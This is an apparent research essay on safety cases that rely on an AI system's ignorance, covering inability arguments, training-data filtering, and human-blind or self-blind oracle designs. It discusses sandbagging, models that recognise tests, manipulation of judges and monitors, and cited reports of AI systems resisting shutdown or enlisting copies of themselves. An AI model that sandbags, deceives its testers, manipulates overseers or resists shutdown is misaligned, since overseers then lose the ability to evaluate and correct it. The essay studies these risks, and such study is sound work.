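To make an inability case, the developer decides how capable a model must be for misuse to become possible, matches this to a score on a set of tests, and shows that the model scores lower. The score *s* in a restriction claim is the same kind of threshold. For a red-teamed case, Google DeepMind suggests giving the red team advantages, because a real attacker may try much harder. For example, the team could know exactly how the safeguards work or attack a weakened version of them. This provides a margin in the difficulty of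 the attack instead of in the score.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy shows how much an inability argument has to cover. The company had to do four things:

1. Map the most likely and serious ways in which someone could cause harm, and argue that it had left out none that carried substantial risk.
2. Run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that the low scores came from the model and not from a fault in the test.
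3. Show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not elicit useful results, even from a version without safety training.
4. Forecast how much further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next full round of tests.

The third step needs its own argument, because the researchers may have failed for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Redwood Research suggests listing the ways a model might underperform, such as sandbagging, reluctance to do harm, or answering as a person would instead of using its own best method. The developer then argues that training the model to comply with all requests removes most of these problems, and that the rest are unlikely.

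The developer could argue that sandbagging is unlikely by showing that the model can't work out how to do it, that its scores follow the trend from earlier models, or that it does well on easy problems and worse on hard ones, as expected. Redwood Research suggested this when it thought models were only just becoming able to reason about deceiving a tester. Later models have shown more signs of recognising tests, so it has become harder to show that a model can't work out how to sandbag. The trend from earlier models is also weak evidence when scores jump between models, as they did on Zero Energy.

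Developers generally expect to stop relying on inability as evidence of safety. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, covers AI systems with the access and skill to sabotage important work. Anthropic writes that the argument that such systems will not do so may at first be simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the company expects developers to add other evidence and safeguards, such as monitoring the systems, restricting their access, and showing that they have no tendency to deceive.

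Under a blind design, the transit planner is supposed to remain ignorant of its judges however good it becomes at designing networks, so its developers can't plan to drop the inability argument once the planner is very capable. The closest published argument is Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to scheme effectively. That case concerned a model with limited abilities, so it didn't have to show that a superhuman system would lack the same knowledge.

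Google DeepMind also assumes what it calls approximate continuity, which means that general AI capabilities will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort increase gradually. This lets it prepare for the abilities that could plausibly arise over the next few increases in scale, rather than for arbitrarily capable systems. A margin needs the same assumption because it has to be larger than any jump in capability from one test to the next.

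Continuity in this sense doesn't limit how much can change in a given number of months. Google DeepMind thinks AI systems that automate research could greatly speed up progress. If such systems doubled the six-month gain in the chemistry example to 60%, the estimate would rise from 43 to 53 and the claim would fail. Developers who test on fixed dates would have to test more often as progress accelerates.

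### Margins fitted to past gains

One objection to these calculations is that they base the expected gain on past experience, which includes some very large gains. New scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's cybersecurity score fourteenfold, and new test software almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Even a threefold gain would raise the chemistry model's corrected score from 33 to about 100, twice the danger level.

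The developers could choose a margin large enough for such cases, but they would then have to reject even models with low measured scores. To allow for a threefold gain at 60% recovery, they would have to reject any chemistry model that scored 10 or more, and to allow for a fourteenfold gain, any model that produced more than two routes.

Defenders of the pragmatic standard can reply, as Redwood Research does, that developers don't have to predict every future gain if they can repeat the evaluation as methods improve. Suppose someone publishes a technique that triples the results of older models. If the chemistry model is still on its developers' servers, they can apply the technique to it within days and restrict access if it crosses the danger level. The margin then only has to cover the period before they finish the retest.

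This is a strong reply for a misuse risk when the model is secure, because attackers and developers can usually read the same published research. It fails if the developers have released the weights or someone has stolen them, because the developers can then repeat the test but can't withdraw the model. The margin would then have to cover every method anyone discovers for as long as copies exist. Anthropic warns that it may be impossible to pass its red-team tests after releasing a model's weights, since fine-tuning probably makes it easy to remove the safeguards.

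Retesting also comes too late when a single mistake can do irreversible harm. If the planner has persuaded its judges to approve a bad network and the city has built it, discovering the hidden knowledge a year later won't undo the damage. The developers of such a system need a margin that covers the most harmful decision it could influence before the next test.

With a blind design, the gain may come from what the planner learns about its judges while it works, through their comments on its designs or other information it receives, rather than from published research. Testing the copy stored before deployment would miss this. The developers would have to test the planner as it is now, including anything it has written down or remembered, and they might not know that anything had changed until they did.

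Repeated tests may also share the first test's blind spot, in which case ten scores of zero provide little more evidence than one. A planner that recognises the tests could also deliberately score zero every time. In its July policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can always make the argument against sabotage, because AI systems may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing". If a system can do this, the developers can't rely on a retest to correct a margin that was too small.

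## Whether designs without knowledge of humans survive

The developers of a human-blind system can't be sure that it has no hidden model of people, so they need to know what would happen if it had one. That depends on the design:

- In an *all-or-nothing design*, any undetected knowledge defeats the safety argument. Suppose developers switch off their monitoring because a system that has never heard of people can't plan to deceive them. Once the system works out that somebody reads its answers, they have no argument left.
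- In a *graded design*, the risk grows with the amount of knowledge. A system that knows only that its judges like short reports can mislead them a little, while one that can predict their reaction to every sentence can mislead them a great deal.
- In a *layered design*, ignorance is one protection among several, and harm follows only if the others fail too.

Only graded and layered designs can rely on the pragmatic standard, because that standard requires a margin. The developers of an all-or-nothing design would have to show that the system has no hidden knowledge of humans at all, and they can't show that with a test score of zero.

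A layered design can tolerate some doubt about whether the system lacks knowledge of humans, provided its other protections would still work if the system had that knowledge. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system has a hidden model of people and would use it to manipulate its operators, and that a monitor catches such an attempt 90% of the time. The chance of undetected manipulation is 0.5%. But if the monitor is a person, the hidden model may also help the system deceive the monitor. If this cuts the monitor's success rate to 50%, the chance of undetected manipulation rises to 2.5%. A protection that involves no human judgement, such as a computer that checks every step of a mathematical proof, doesn't have this weakness.

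### Keeping one topic out of a system's thinking

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, considers an AI system that does not model some part of reality, or models it only in a restricted way, with less than the best possible accuracy. If the system can modify itself, it must also have no preference for removing the restriction. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build such a system.

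Yudkowsky asks how an AI system could be very good at predicting everything in the world except what is in your basement. This is difficult because most facts are linked to many others. The basement might affect your electricity bill, the sounds in your kitchen and the parcels that arrive at your door, so knowing what is in it would help a system predict these things. Yudkowsky expects many simple solutions to produce something that isn't technically a model of the basement but does the same job. A tester who looked inside the system for a model of the basement might then find nothing and wrongly conclude that the knowledge had been excluded.

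His other example is a mathematical system that never knows whether 333 is a prime number. A number whose digits add up to nine is divisible by nine, so the system would have to ignore this rule whenever it encountered 333. It would also have trouble multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1). Its designers would have to interfere with a general rule and with ordinary multiplication to exclude one fact.

These examples are about complete exclusion. Yudkowsky adds that people usually want an exclusion for a practical reason, and that some imperfect level of exclusion would be enough for that purpose. The designers might not need both zero accuracy about the excluded topic and perfect accuracy about everything else. They could, for example, accept worse predictions of your electricity bill in exchange for less knowledge of your basement. They would still have to decide how much knowledge is too much,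 which depends on why they want the exclusion.

*Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, applies the idea to minds. A *genie* here is an AI system that carries out limited tasks for its user. A *behaviorist genie* models minds in no more detail than an approved class of models allows, though it may be extremely good at understanding material objects and technology. The restriction has several purposes, and the tolerable amount of knowledge differs for each.

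One purpose is to stop the system from manipulating its programmers, a risk that presumably grows as its model of them improves. Another is to avoid *mindcrime*, which could occur if a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person were itself a being that can suffer. There may be a level of detail below which no simulation suffers, which would leave room for a safety margin, but nobody knows where that level is. A third purpose is to keep the system from modelling distant alien civilisations. According to Arbital, this exclusion should do little damage to the system's other knowledge, because there are no visible aliens on which that knowledge could depend. Excluding knowledge of people is much harder, because they have left traces on almost everything the system might work with.

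Arbital outlines two ways to build such a genie. In one, the system detects when a problem is about to turn into a problem about minds, and switches to the approved models. It would have to reliably detect every attempt to model a human, even when it was modelling something that humans only partly affect. In the other, the designers understand every algorithm in the system, and human monitors approve each new subject before the system may model it. Never approving programmer manipulation as a subject might achieve most of the design's purpose acceptably well, provided the system never gets around the list of approved subjects.

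Human approval helps testers by leaving a record of what the system has been allowed to think about. But it could take a lot of labor. Arbital imagines a system that tries to open a new subject every second. If each check took ten minutes, 600 people would have to be checking at any moment. Approved subjects could also teach the system about humans, since it can hardly model road traffic without learning something about drivers.

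A behaviorist genie would still need most of the other safety measures for genies, including *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, so ignorance of humans would be only one of its safeguards. A commenter on the Arbital page finds it hard to imagine a system that its developers can more or less control until it starts thinking about people. The commenter argues that such a system would have something deeply wrong with it that would probably cause harm in another way. This is a good objection to using ignorance to restrain a system that would otherwise betray its makers. The objection is weaker if the aim is to stop a system with no hostile aim from drifting towards whatever its judges like, because that drift can happen without a deep fault.

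### Systems that work only on science

*Thoughts on Human Models* mainly argues that less information about people is better, which suits a graded design. For instance, a programming error might make a system pursue the opposite of its intended objective. That would be much worse if the objective came from human preferences than if it concerned abstract puzzles.

Kumar and Garrabrant also list difficulties with their own proposal. Besides the human information that leaks in through the task itself, they name three:

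- Usefulness. Someone may build a system that proves theorems or assembles materials atom by atom, but it is unclear how to get from there to a better future without a system that takes account of what people value.
- Specification. When people write down an objective explicitly, they usually leave out something they care about. A system that models people might fill the gap, but a human-blind system can't.
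- Performance. Modelling humans may simply be the best way to do some tasks well. Developers may want to copy some aspect of human thinking, and information about human preferences may come with it.

Each of these gives developers a reason to let some knowledge of people back in. A system needs the equivalent of about 20 yes-or-no facts about people's wishes to pick the one design they want from a million. A graded design could therefore start with a comfortable margin and lose it through a series of sensible improvements. Kumar and Garrabrant recommend deciding early whether a system should model humans at all, because if modeling them is a bad idea, it is best avoided completely.

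Hubinger (2020) makes a more specific proposal, which he calls STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for reading what happens inside a model, to make sure that it doesn't think about anything outside those problems. These tools add a second safeguard to the choice of training problems.

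Hubinger points out that the sandbox condition isn't sufficient, because a model that considers only things inside its sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside it. For example, a model that designs search programs and doesn't know that people exist could still write a program that learns about its users once somebody runs it. The restriction claim would not hold for that program even though it held for the model, so the testers would have to examine both.

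He suggests that developers could either try to prevent the model from developing any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or ensure that every such search is *myopic*, meaning that it evaluates answers by a fixed standard and not by their consequences. He hopes that the absence of human models would make either condition easier to enforce. Without a condition like these, he thinks the most capable STEM systems would probably come into conflict with people, because almost any ambitious goal gives a system reasons to seek things like resources. Ignorance of people would make this conflict less dangerous but would not remove its cause.

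STEM AI could still be very valuable. Hubinger mentions protein folding and nanotechnology, which could bring huge economic gains and help cure major illnesses. But he notes that STEM AI is the only one of his eleven proposals that can't help make other AI systems safe. Its safety depends on not thinking about people, which includes not thinking about how to make AI systems do what people want. He worries that STEM AI could produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making that AI safer.

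### Hiding information from the system

Christiano considers ignorance for a narrower purpose in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He wants a system to answer honestly, not just as a human would. The system could learn to answer as a human would by reusing a model of humans that it already has. If it had no information about humans, it would have no such model to reuse.

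Christiano thinks some leakage is inevitable in practice. A system that studies objects people have made learns something about how people reason and which concepts they find natural. It might then use this to predict the answers people expect, and end up somewhere between honesty and imitation. He says that moderate leakage might be fine but would make him quite uncomfortable. The risk would then depend on how much leaks, and nobody knows how quickly it rises.

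Hiding information also doesn't block another way of learning the habit. To train the system to answer questions, people have to show it which answers they accept. Christiano thinks this already gives the system enough information to work out how humans see the world. A perfect filter on its other data wouldn't help, because the information comes from the training that makes the system useful.

He objects more broadly that this approach resembles *security through obscurity*, the practice of protecting something by hiding how it works. The developers would be trying to keep a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He prefers secrets like a random key, which has no connection to anything an attacker can observe and can be replaced if it leaks. Neither is true of human psychology, which is connected to everything people do.

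Testers would also find it hard to measure the leakage, because they can't rerun history with different humans, and any program they train to look for the knowledge may learn it independently. Christiano prefers methods that would work even if the system had a good model of humans. He would return to hiding information only if other approaches failed.

### Is it easier to see what a system thinks about than what it intends?

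By 2021, Garrabrant had come to think that the best reason to avoid human models was a different one, that avoiding them makes a system easier to test. He told Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, that if developers allow a system to model humans, they have to distinguish honest uses of the model from manipulation, which he saw no hope of doing. If they forbid human models altogether, they only have to distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about humans. Garrabrant guessed that people might learn to do this, even for superhuman thoughts about physics, if they really tried for twenty years.

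If he is right, developers could get evidence that elicitation doesn't provide by detecting when the system's reasoning moves to a forbidden subject. They wouldn't need to get the system to reveal its knowledge or judge whether its answers were correct. This helps most when the task has nothing to do with people. A system that designs transit networks has good reason to consider passengers, so an alarm triggered by every thought about humans would produce constant false alarms.

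Shah agreed that manipulation is hard to detect in a system that models humans, but he was much more optimistic about *oversight*, people's ability to examine and correct what a system does. He thought human modelling was a matter of degree and depended mostly on the task. In his view, developers should prefer to use AI for physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing, for example, but shouldn't try to avoid human models entirely.

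His main reason is that avoiding them gives up much of this oversight. Developers can reward a system for its results alone, or they can also give feedback on the reasoning behind them. Feedback on reasoning contains a lot of information about the people who give it. Shah accepted this point during the conversation and guessed, with numbers he admitted were invented, that such feedback might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold but might add 1% in a marketing system, because marketing already involves so much knowledge of people.

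A physics system whose developers never judge its reasoning might get correct results in ways that nobody understands, which Garrabrant accepted as a real drawback. Its developers might have to let it discover, through a huge search similar to evolution, how to reason, and the result could be alien to them. He considered this a different kind of risk from poor oversight of human models and didn't claim to know which was greater. Developers who choose a design without knowledge of humans may therefore be giving up one protection to gain another, when they hoped to add one.

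Shah's other reason is usefulness, since he thought it would be much easier for an AI system to learn general reasoning from humans than to discover it from scratch. Some science can be done without human models, and he gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. But he considered relying on oversight more than a hundred times as likely to lead to a good outcome overall. Garrabrant also thought that a plan based on human-blind systems was unlikely to succeed. He was pessimistic about every other plan too, so he wanted researchers to explore an option few were working on.

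Shah and Garrabrant largely agreed about the limits of such a design. Shah thought a science-only system would be lower-risk while it was only somewhat smarter than people, because it would need to understand humans to turn on them successfully. He was far more afraid of a much more capable system. If it had goals, it might seek more resources and so have a reason to study the outside world. It could then learn about humans very quickly. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to use such systems forever.

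A test showing that a system knows little about humans is useful only until the system learns more, and a fast learner may pass the test and then teach itself psychology within hours. For such a system, a graded design is close to all-or-nothing, because knowing only that people exist is enough to start learning more.

A human-blind system could also be dangerous if it understands agents in general. An audience member suggested that such a system might attack whoever is running it, even if it doesn't know that they are human. Shah thought that developers of human-blind systems should probably exclude general reasoning about agents as well. Garrabrant wasn't sure that was possible, because a system may need such reasoning to do anything very powerful. A restriction claim that covers only human psychology would not rule out this danger.

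### Evidence from a system's training

Testers who can't rule out a shared blind spot can look for evidence outside elicitation, most obviously in the system's training. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its training is enough to show, without any prompting, that it can't predict how an official will react to a proposal.

Such evidence lowers *p*, the chance before any testing that the system has the knowledge, but not *q*, the chance of a shared blind spot. If *p* is small enough, the testers can tolerate a fairly large *q*.

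It is easy to be confident that AlphaGo Zero lacks knowledge of humans because it can do little besides play Go. A system that could do useful research would need far more varied data, and the evidence that it lacked this knowledge would be limited by how well the testers understood that data. Even a database of protein sequences contains information about people, because scientists chose which proteins to sequence, often for their importance to medicine. If the testers don't recognise this as information about people, they may overlook the same knowledge in both kinds of evidence, the training record and the system's answers to their questions.

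#### Removing a topic from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data to remove information about biological threats. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and their strongest filter discarded every training document that contained at least two of these terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage.

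The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately, and their general abilities showed no apparent loss. Further training on Wikipedia articles about other subjects didn't give them the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking. This is about as close as anyone has come to ignorance by design in a language model, at least for the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that a different attack might elicit more knowledge from their models.

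Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens from the training data, since a harmless document can contain a few revealing words. Their most effective version replaced each medical token with a placeholder. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power.

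The filtered models scored near chance on questions from two sets of medical exams and did slightly worse in the related subject of biology. They showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for its use on larger systems.

But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from material it finds with a search tool. They cite OpenAI's GPT-2, which learned from English documents containing occasional snippets of French and picked up enough for people to elicit some basic French. Rathi and Radford also relied on labellers far more capable than the models they trained. Developers of a superhuman system would have no such labeller, so its data would be hard to filter for the same reason that the system is hard to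 test.

Their filtered models could still recognise the missing subject. A simple probe could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in these models as in unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew. Rathi and Radford think the models were distinguishing words they had learned from words they hadn't. This helped in teaching the models to refuse medical questions, but it would be a drawback in a human-blind system, because a system that can roughly identify what it doesn't know has a starting point for finding out.

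Filtering also has an effect outside language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares a protein model trained without certain viral data with an unfiltered one. The filtered model's rank correlation (a measure of how well two rankings agree) with laboratory measurements of viral proteins was 0.116 lower. Training on the withheld data removed the gap, which is good evidence that the missing data caused it. When both models instead received further training on a mixture that included viral data, the filtered model's correlation was 0.063 lower, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results show reduced skill, which is what a graded design needs, but they don't show that the skill was absent.

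#### Knowledge that survives the filter

Removing the text that states a fact from a model's training data doesn't always remove the model's knowledge of that fact. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that small models lost only 3.2 to 3.7 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers removed the data supporting the tested facts. Of the models trained on Wikipedia, the full model knew just 261 facts that the filtered one didn't. These models knew little to begin with, and the multiple-choice format let them choose some answers by association. Even so, a developer who assumed that the filtering had removed the knowledge would often have been wrong.

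*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains part of the reason mathematically. If developers completely remove a set of harmful documents, the trained weights have zero mutual information with that set. But the weights can still contain knowledge that supports the harmful task, because the model can learn it from safe documents. So a training record that proves a model never saw a certain book doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge in it.

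According to the same work, the slow relearning of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* may not be due only to missing knowledge. A change to a model's internal coordinates that takes little compute can alter how fast it learns in a relearning attack without changing its answers. This could eliminate or reverse the filtered models' apparent advantage. Slow relearning is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems, since a model that has the knowledge can also be made slow to reveal it.

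*DETER* (2026) acknowledges that every filter only estimates which data will teach a model the unwanted subject, and proposes a second defence on top of filtering. It uses the documents that the filter removes with the most confidence as examples, during the main training, of what the model should not learn. The resulting models were substantially harder to teach the subject by fine-tuning than models with filtering alone, and lost little of their other ability.

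Training a system away from documents about people may be a good defence against misuse, but it is an awkward fit for a design meant to exclude knowledge of humans, because the system has to process those documents during the training. If the training only suppressed the knowledge, the developers would have created a hidden model of people that their tests might miss.

### Why people are harder to leave out than a topic

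O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering worked for them but worked less well for researchers who tried to remove toxic language. They think it works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, that a model can get only from a small part of its training data, but they don't expect it to work for general tendencies, such as writing offensive text, which need no precise knowledge. Much of what a system would need to influence people is closer to a general tendency. For example, it could learn that people prefer confident answers even if its training data included no psychology textbooks.

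Information about people is also spread across nearly all the data. Suppose a developer has a billion documents and a filter that catches 99% of the relevant ones. If 1% of the documents reveal something about biological threats, the filter misses 100,000 of them and leaves about 990 million documents for training. If 90% reveal something about people, it misses 9 million and leaves only about 109 million. The system would have much less to learn from, and about one document in twelve would still reveal something about people.

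Even this assumes that someone can tell which documents are relevant. A page about viruses usually mentions viruses, but a page can reveal something about people without mentioning them. The height of the steps in a staircase shows how far people can comfortably lift their feet, and the comments in a computer program show what its author expected other programmers to find confusing. A keyword filter would let both through. Rathi and Radford similarly distinguish text about a subject from text that improves a model's ability in it, and they could filter out only the first kind.

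Finally, testers can measure ignorance of biological threats with several hundred questions that specialists wrote, but no comparable list exists of what a system would have to know about people to become dangerous. A filtered model that failed every question in a psychology exam might still have learned from its training rewards which kinds of mistakes its operators overlook.

Evidence from filtering therefore gives little support to a human-blind system trained on ordinary text, even if the filter works well on a single science. It is more relevant to a system trained on generated mathematics or simulated physics, where the developers can account for nearly all the data the system has received. Such a system could meet the pragmatic standard if its design tolerates some leakage and doesn't depend on ignorance alone. Its developers would also have to control what it can learn after the test,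 including from the people who give it problems and react to its answers.

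## Whether designs without knowledge of themselves survive

A self-blind system can read any amount about computers and AI projects, including the machine it runs on, as long as it never identifies that machine as itself. This design leaves out much less than one that excludes everything people have touched. But the whole safety argument may then depend on one missing belief, which a system can acquire very quickly.

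### An oracle with no entry for itself

Byrnes's proposal in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* starts with a program trained to predict masked parts of internet data from the rest. To do this well, the program has to build a *world-model*, an internal description of how things are and how they change. Neither the program nor anything it causes has special status in this world-model. That rules out agents trained by reinforcement learning, which represent their own actions as a special category.

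The oracle does not know that it receives questions or gives answers, so its operators need ordinary software to query it. This software searches for the most probable way to reach a cancer cure, writes the result to a disk and stops. The result might describe a university scientist who combines two therapies, which the operators would then combine themselves.

The result could leave out something important, such as that the therapy starts a plague. Byrnes wasn't very worried about this, because operators can ask follow-up questions about a therapy's effects and reject scenarios that the oracle considers wildly improbable. He expected any wrong answers to be honest mistakes.

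Suppose the newspapers report the cancer cure, the oracle reads them, and its operators ask a second question, about Alzheimer's disease. The oracle might now predict that scientists in Mexico will get the cure from their famous AI oracle. To describe that cure, it has to predict what the machine in Mexico would say, without realising that it is that machine. If it wrongly believed that the machine manipulates people, it would output manipulative advice as a sincere forecast. Byrnes thought such a specific mistake extremely unlikely, but he still advised operators to ask how a group with no access to any AI oracle would find the cure.

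### Shah's objection and Byrnes's corrections

Rohin Shah, commenting on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, doubted that anyone could recognise a self-unaware system in advance and thought that nobody knew how to build one. He also gave a reason to expect systems to become aware of themselves. Predicting what will happen in the world is often easier if you know that you affect it. For example, an oracle that recognised its own influence on cancer research could better predict next month's medical news. Training for accurate prediction may therefore favour the self-knowledge that the designers want to leave out.

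Byrnes had offered three examples of self-unaware systems: a future descendant of the language model GPT-2, a program modelled on the human neocortex, and a computer with unlimited processing power that searches for the best predictor of the internet. Shah thought the first two could easily become self-aware. The neocortex program sounded to him like a description of humans, who are self-aware.

Byrnes then corrected two of his claims. He had written that any program that runs a fixed computation on its inputs is self-unaware, because it gives the same answer wherever it runs. Shah replied that a reinforcement learning agent can be such a program, and Byrnes marked the claim as wrong. Byrnes had also written that the ideal computer would never conclude that it was a computer, but he later noted that this computer only chooses a predictive program, and that it isn't obvious whether the chosen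 program would be self-unaware.

The second correction matters for neural networks too. Engineers understand the procedure that trained GPT-2 far better than they understand GPT-2. Even if they could show that the training procedure has no concept of itself, the model it produces might have a concept of itself.

### Knowing that a machine exists and knowing that one is that machine

*Third-person knowledge* of a system is what an outsider could know about it, such as that an AI oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and that hospitals follow its advice. A system has *first-person knowledge* if it connects such facts with itself, for instance by recognizing that it is that oracle and that what it writes will therefore change what hospitals do. Byrnes thought that no amount of third-person information could produce a first-person perspective, and compared this to David Hume's argument that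 no one can derive what they ought to do from facts alone.

Even if he is right, a system with very little first-person knowledge may be able to work out the rest. In his exchange with Shah, Byrnes described a belief that his design would have to exclude, namely that the system is a predictive world-model and probably runs on hardware somewhere. A system with this belief could look for that hardware in news stories about AI projects. If the news described 1,000 candidates, ten yes-or-no facts that each halved the list would identify the right one. The date of the latest event in its data might provide one such fact, and the languages it predicts best another.

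Deliberate manipulation and self-preservation, the dangers Byrnes wanted to prevent, require first-person knowledge. The Alzheimer's question shows a different danger, which requires only third-person knowledge. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) warns about models that predict the output of other AI systems. Suppose operators ask for the text of an important research paper from 2040, and the oracle expects AI systems to write most papers by then. It will try to write what such a system would write, including anything harmful the system might hide in the paper.

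Some dangers may not require self-knowledge. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that evolution has no self-knowledge but has still produced organisms that preserve themselves. Another applied this to prediction projects. If projects whose answers happen to favour their own survival last longer, most surviving projects will eventually give such answers.

Byrnes replied by distinguishing repeating whatever happened to work, as a population of bacteria does, from planning ahead, as a person does. He thought that only planning was unusually dangerous, and that a system needs first-person knowledge to plan its effects on the real world. The first commenter then imagined a program whose only aim is to fill memory with zeros. It gets through a security hole by accident, floods the internet with traffic and eventually does enormous damage without understanding any of it. The commenter admitted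 that this would take a lot of luck. Ignorance probably makes such accidents much rarer, but it doesn't rule them out.

### Why a test can supply the knowledge it looks for

Testers can ask the chemistry model about a compound without giving away the production route, but it is much harder to ask a system about itself without telling it something. The question "Are you the oracle in Mexico?" implies that there is a "you", that somebody expects an answer, and that the machine in Mexico is a likely candidate. If the system answers yes, the testers can't easily tell whether it knew beforehand. Fine-tuning is worse, because training a system to answer questions about itself teaches it that it has a self to describe.

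Testers can keep a test out of the real system's memory by testing a copy and deleting it afterwards, but the copy's answers are still hard to interpret.

It would be better to look for signs that the system uses first-person knowledge. Suppose testers give some copies of the oracle a news report that operators will shut down a machine in Mexico if it forecasts rain, and give other copies the same report about a machine in Chile. All the copies then forecast the weather in Norway for 400 days. If the oracle doesn't connect either machine with itself, the two groups should forecast rain about equally often. If the Chile group forecasts rain on 50% of days and the Mexico group on 40%, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

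If there were no gap, the testers would learn much less, because the system might still know that it is the machine in Mexico. It might not care about being shut down, it might not believe the report, or it might realise that somebody planted the report as a test and keep its forecasts unchanged for that reason.

The testers could also compare how well the oracle predicts its own future answers with how well an equally capable system predicts them from the same records. If the oracle did much better, it might be using itself as the model. But it might use its own workings to predict any similar machine, so the testers would need to include similar machines in the comparison. A low score wouldn't show ignorance. Byrnes notes that no system can predict itself perfectly, because it would have to simulate itself simulating itself, without end.

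#### Answers that come back as data

Even a reliable test result may not stay true, because the system can later encounter its own answers. Once hospitals adopt the cancer cure, later data will contain papers about it, interviews with the operators and perhaps transcripts of the tests. A system that learns from this data gets repeated chances to notice that the machine in the news gives the same answers it does.

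The operators could try to remove every trace of the oracle from its data. One commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* had worked for an advertising data company that removed personal details from its records before exporting them from the European Union. The records then met the legal standard, but the company later found that it could still narrow any customer down to about three people. Byrnes agreed that such cleaning would be very difficult, which was why he wanted to keep the system from learning about its own operations instead of hiding their effects on the world from it.

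#### What current models show

Researchers already test language models for this kind of knowledge. Laine, Chughtai and colleagues built the Situational Awareness Dataset to do so in 2024 (cited in *AI Awareness*, 2025). A high score on such a test isn't enough to show first-person knowledge, because a model can learn to write "I am a language model" from examples, just as it learns to write "Paris is in France", without ever using the sentence to decide anything.

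Behaviour that depends on a system's knowledge of itself is better evidence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies in which AI systems detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour, and in which they resisted shutdown. A system that behaves differently because it is the one under test is using a first-person fact. The sharp rise in evaluation awareness during one OpenAI training run suggests that ordinary training can increase such knowledge quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to enlist another instance of itself are also hard to explain if the model knew nothing about its relation to its copies.

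None of these findings measures how much a model knows about itself, but one clear success is enough to refute a claim of self-blindness. Developers therefore can't call a current language model self-blind just because it fails a few questions about itself. They would have to design a system that never gains knowledge of itself.

### Separating self-knowledge by construction

Byrnes suggested doing this in the program itself. Designers would mark some variables as part of the world-model and others as knowledge about the system's own operation, then prove that the two never mix. They would also have to prevent accidental leaks. For example, if the computer took slightly longer to read a 1 from memory than a 0, and the program could detect the difference, it could learn something about its hardware.

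Such a proof would be valuable because it doesn't depend on the system's answers. Like AlphaGo Zero's training record, it would lower *p*, the probability before testing that the system has the knowledge. But it would cover only information that reaches the world-model from the system's own operation. The system could still read about the machine in Mexico and infer the connection, so the proof wouldn't show that the system lacks the knowledge.

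How far the proof lowers *p* depends on how often a predictor would make this inference unprompted. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, a post from 2021, Byrnes was slightly hopeful that it would be rare. He saw nothing in the training that would push a predictor to consider the effects of its own processing on the outside world. But he also gave the counterexample of people who take seriously the idea that our universe is a computer simulation. They may occasionally act to influence whoever is running it, even though nobody trained them to. One commenter objected that a deceptive model could arise without any such push, because it was the simplest model that did well in training.

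A design that relies on self-blindness alone lacks the margin that the pragmatic standard requires, because a system that came to believe only that it exists could work out everything else from there. The separation could still serve as one safeguard among several, alongside limits on what the oracle can do and independent checks of its answers.

Even as a layer, the design has drawbacks. Byrnes considered it incompatible with reinforcement learning, which most of the leading AI systems use, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). A person also has to read each answer and act on it. Byrnes expected the oracle to start modelling itself immediately if the designers turned it into an agent.

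### Why Byrnes moved on

Sixteen days after the original post, Byrnes replaced it with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. He now thought it "entirely unnecessary" for the system to be unaware of itself. He also thought that cutting the system off from information about its own reasoning might make it worse at modelling the world, because knowing how it came to believe something is useful.

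He proposed other restrictions instead. The designers would choose all the training data, and its order, before training began. They would turn off learning before asking the system anything. The system would only answer questions, without requesting more data or running simulations. Operators would ask only about hypothetical situations that exclude the system, such as how somebody might design a better solar cell in a world without advanced AI.

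Byrnes later added a note that he was no longer excited about this direction either. He explains in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* that he had come to believe AI with general human-level abilities probably requires reinforcement learning, not just prediction, though he acknowledged that others disagree. So he abandoned the oracle mainly because he doubted it could become capable enough, not because he had found a way for it to escape control.

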